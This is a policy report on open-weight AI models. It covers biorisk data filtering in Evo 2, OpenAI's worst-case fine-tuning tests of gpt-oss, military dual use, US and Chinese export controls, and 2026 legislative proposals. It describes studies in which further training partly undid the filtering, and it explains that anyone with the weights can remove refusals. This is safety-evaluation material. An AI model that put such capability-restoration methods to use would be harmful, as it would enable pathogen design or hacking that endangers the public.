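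Evo 2's developers left viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms out of its training data, so that nobody could easily use the model to design a human pathogen. They kept viruses that infect bacteria. As they intended, Evo 2 performed badly on the excluded viruses, which also makes it less useful to people who develop vaccines or study how viruses evolve.

The caution was reasonable. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo models to write complete genomes for viruses that attack bacteria, and that 16 of the viruses worked in the laboratory. Those viruses are harmless to people, but the result suggests that a model trained on human viruses might eventually be used to write working genomes for viruses that infect people.

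Later tests of the exclusion showed that further training can restore some of the missing ability without the need for a new model. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards* (2025), Black, Hanke and colleagues trained Evo 2 further on the kind of data its developers had left out. On one prediction task, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1, it then reached about 0.6, which is too weak to be of much use. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025), Wei, Che and colleagues also found that some of the excluded knowledge returned quickly with more training. They suspected that the model had picked up part of it from the data that remained.

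Filtering therefore seems to have held up better in *Deep Ignorance* than in Evo 2. This may be because dangerous facts in English appear in particular documents, whereas viruses share much of their biology with the organisms they infect, so the model can still learn something about viruses from the remaining genomes. This is only a guess, because the tests also differed a great deal.

### Worst-case testing of gpt-oss

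Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous others could make the model. It had already filtered some chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material out of the training data. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers then trained the model to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks, giving it web browsing for biology and a programming environment for hacking.

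Both versions did worse than OpenAI's own hosted model, o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of danger. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have slightly raised the best available ability in biology, but it did not substantially advance it. OpenAI took these results as support for releasing the model.

This is a better test than asking an unmodified model dangerous questions and counting the refusals, because it assumes the refusals will disappear. OpenAI's researchers also had more skill and computing power than most attackers would. But they had only the techniques and tools of 2025, and people can still download gpt-oss and combine it with newer ones.

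Comparing new models with existing open ones can let the total danger grow quickly, even if every developer shows that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last one. Ten releases that each raise some dangerous ability by 5% would together raise it by 63%, though no single release would look like a large step. A fixed limit, such as OpenAI's "High" level, avoids this problem if the developer doesn't loosen it when a competitor releases a stronger model.

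### Why none of this keeps a model out of an army

Filtering and worst-case testing target a few abilities, such as designing pathogens. These abilities could cause enormous harm, few people have a legitimate need for them, and they depend on specialist knowledge that a developer can find and remove. Most of the abilities an army wants from a language model have none of these features.

An aid worker can use a model that translates between Arabic and English to ask a patient where it hurts, and a soldier can use the same model to read intercepted messages. Both need the same grammar and mostly the same words, so no set of training documents teaches only what the soldier needs. A developer could remove military manuals from the training data, but an army has plenty of its own and can supply them in the prompt or train the model on them, as the makers of ChatBIT did.

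| Ability | What a developer could remove | What civilians would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Designing dangerous viruses | Specialist papers, some genomes | Some help with vaccines and virology |
| Finding flaws in software | Texts about hacking, but not the understanding of code | Help with fixing the same flaws |
| Recognising vehicles in aerial photographs | Pictures of military vehicles, which an army can add back | Very little |
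| Translating | Nothing that serves only soldiers | Translation |
| Planning deliveries | Nothing that serves only soldiers | Planning |

The second row, hacking, is the most difficult. A model that understands a program well enough to repair a security flaw also understands it well enough to exploit the flaw. This makes hacking closer to translation than to pathogen design, because the harmful ability is hard to separate from the useful one. Developers of hosted models can deal with this by checking who their customers are, but developers of open-weight models can't.

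These measures therefore do almost nothing for a volunteer who does not want to help any army. They could even make a model more acceptable to a defence ministry, which also does not want the ability to design pathogens to spread.

### Published technology and American export rules

American export controls treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. The rules do not cover technology or software that is already "published", meaning that it is available to the public without limits on passing it on. Posting a file on a public website is enough, so an open-source project can accept users in any country without applying for export licences. Sanctions can still apply, as the Linux kernel's maintainers learned.

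The exemption had an odd result in the 1990s, when the US government restricted exports of strong encryption programs on disk but not in books. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book in 1995, shipped copies abroad and scanned the pages back into a computer. The government largely dropped its controls on published encryption in 2000.

The US government can also narrow the export-control exemption for published material by regulation. Since 2020, export rules have covered files that let a computer-controlled machine make a firearm, even when somebody posts them online. A rule could treat the weights of dangerous models similarly. The exemption may currently discourage caution. Weights that anybody can download count as published, but weights shared only with approved users may not, so the more careful release could need a licence.

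In 2024 the US government saw no need for such a rule. The NTIA, which advises the president on telecommunications, recommended collecting evidence about open-weight models, comparing it with set thresholds and acting only if the risks were significant enough.

The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion, published on 13 January 2025, was the first attempt to control weights themselves. It mainly concerned chips, but it also created a category for the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, which companies would need a licence to send to most countries. It exempted published weights. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a stronger model. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed some closed models from control.

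*The open-weight paradox* argues that exempting open models left most open-source AI development outside the controls. Officials at the time thought the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks, and no published model was known to have passed the 10^26 threshold. Writers for Just Security, a site on law and security policy, supported the exemption because they thought partial limits on access to information would be porous and would disrupt innovation. They preferred to assess each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release.

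The framework never took effect. The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would rescind the framework.

### The order to Anthropic

Thirteen months later, on 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The department imposed the requirement because of the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for all its customers worldwide.

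FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) reports that the government had removed the controls by early July. The controls had applied to models whose owners could monitor customers and close accounts, but not to published models that nobody can monitor.

Foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off from a hosted American model overnight. In Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026), Saif Khan, a specialist in technology policy, predicted that much of the world would, at least on the margin, come to prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier ones. An essay on Lawfare, a site about national security law, called it a fallacy that the United States stays ahead by denying its best models to others. Like the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic, the order gave customers a reason to want weights on their own machines,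 but these customers were worried about the American government rather than the supplier.

### Proposals in late 2026

In July 2026 American officials were considering retaliatory restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which they said had been trained on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table", according to another essay on Lawfare. Technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which said that open-source software underlies systems used by the US military. The letter had more than 150 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and later more than 230.

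Some people accused Anthropic, which sells only hosted models, of wanting a ban on open-weight models to protect its business. Its chief executive denied this in *Our position on open-weights models* (Amodei, 2026), saying that the company had never advocated a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities were "a public good". His main worry was that an authoritarian government might build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thought this danger did not depend on whether the weights were public. Nvidia also has a financial interest in the debate, since people who run their own models need chips.

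Congress has proposals to promote open models and to block unsafe ones. One bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Their draft would also override state AI laws. A House discussion draft from June would override state laws on AI development for three years. That draft came days after President Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

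Three members of the House published the outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, on 19 November. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports from frontier labs, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states adopt stronger protections. The government would get "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The announcement, Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), does not single out open weights, but the emergency power would work differently for them. The government could order a company to switch off a hosted model during an emergency, but with a published model it would have to act before the emergency, based on tests.

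Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls banning open models "a terrible idea" but argues against exempting their developers from the duty to reduce foreseeable risks. This seems right insofar as the duty applies before release. A requirement to keep monitoring users would amount to a ban, because no developer of open weights could meet it.

On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (Dille, 2026) reports that the group cited lower costs across many industries.

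### China's draft

China's choices may matter more, because most of the strongest open-weight models come from there. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* lists three strategic reasons the Chinese government has encouraged open weights: to hedge against American chip controls, to expand the market for Chinese chips, and to spread Chinese technical standards to poorer countries.

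By July 2026 China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, and the options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later that month, CNAS described the proposal as a sign that Beijing's long-standing support for open weights may be shifting.

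Beijing's proposed AI export controls could still allow open-weight releases. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would not cover technology already in the public domain or the use of a model through a website or app, and that open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The most important open question is whether a developer would need a licence before first releasing a model. If Moonshot AI needed one, Beijing could refuse it, and the exemption for published technology would protect only the models that are already out. The public consultation ended on 15 November.

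The draft would also prohibit exports of the core technology of AI agents that serve China's national defence, according to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. This would hardly satisfy the objectors at NixOS, because export controls limit which foreign armies get a technology but don't restrict the army of the country that writes them.

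### Could a government ban open weights?

A government could ban open-weight models by forbidding its own developers to publish weights, websites to host them, or companies to use them. In *Where the Weight Lies* (2026), Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma ask whether anyone could implement such a ban and how it would affect countries' control over their digital systems.

Each form of ban would affect some people much more than others. A ban on publishing would bind Meta and OpenAI but not Moonshot AI. A ban on hosting could remove models from Hugging Face, an American-owned site, but Alibaba runs a similar site in China and people could share the files directly. A ban on use would work on banks and hospitals, which have lawyers and auditors, but hardly at all on criminals. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risk, but only at the right points in the chain, since developers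 lose control of a model once they publish it. Before publication, the government can inspect the company, and the file exists in only a few places.

In the United States, any rule that requires permission to publish also raises a free speech question. Courts in the encryption disputes of the 1990s treated source code as expression protected by the First Amendment. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unlawful prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official approval before speaking. The full court withdrew the opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government loosened the rules before a final ruling.

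It is unclear whether the same reasoning covers weights. Programmers read source code to learn from each other, but nobody reads a model's billions of numbers. Henderson and Lemley's doubt about copyright also applies here, because an automated process sets the weights and it is hard to say which person is expressing what. Vagle thinks any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections whether or not the reasoning covers them. In older film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required quick decisions and prompt court review, and put the burden of proof on the censor. Similar rules would suit a licensing office for models fairly well, and would stop it from blocking a release by never answering the application.

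### A lag of months

The case for acting soon rests on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking. In October, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The gap in more general ability may be shorter. In December, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six.

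By Epoch AI's estimate, the hacking abilities that led the US government to restrict Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026 should be available in downloadable models around the turn of the year. The estimate is rough, because the average lag between closed and open models is a weak guide to any one ability, and models can score better on benchmarks than they perform in real use. The largest open models also need expensive hardware. Still, the estimate suggests that controls on closed models give defenders months rather than years to prepare.

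Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, note that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their models often showed more biological expertise than human experts. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, written for UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warns that open-source AI could spread to malicious non-state groups and finds that policy has not kept pace. Such groups gain the most from downloadable models because, unlike large armies, they usually can't build or buy their own.

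Opponents of restrictions mostly accept that the risks exist but argue that restrictions would do more harm. Just Security has published the argument that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to build a frontier model, so if American developers stopped publishing weights, those users would move to Chinese models and China's progress would not slow. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that open systems are not inherently less secure than closed ones, and that rules penalising them would favour companies selling closed models.

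Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation argues in Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* that open-weight models protect activists' privacy. A dissident who plans a protest with a hosted model leaves a record that a government can demand or a spy can steal, while using a model on her own laptop leaves no record elsewhere. Many activists also have no bank card that an American company will accept. Gladstein concedes that phone-sized models are too weak to run the assistants that activists need. A rule that covered only the most powerful models would therefore affect them little today, but more as small models improve.

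Armies also have an interest in open weights, for the reasons that led Meta to offer them Llama. CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* examines where regulation of the commercial market could affect defence production. A rule meant to keep dangerous abilities from terrorists could also leave the US armed forces with fewer suppliers, and would probably push them towards the few companies that can afford a licence.

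The argument that foreign developers would supply the models anyway is strong against a ban by the United States alone, but much weaker against limits that China shares. China's draft would prevent some of the same misuse that U.S. officials worry about, including systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. In September the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. If both required developers to run tests like OpenAI's before publishing their strongest models, and to filter out the most dangerous biology, researchers and dissidents would lose very little, soldiers could still translate with the same models as everyone else, and neither country's companies would gain an advantage.
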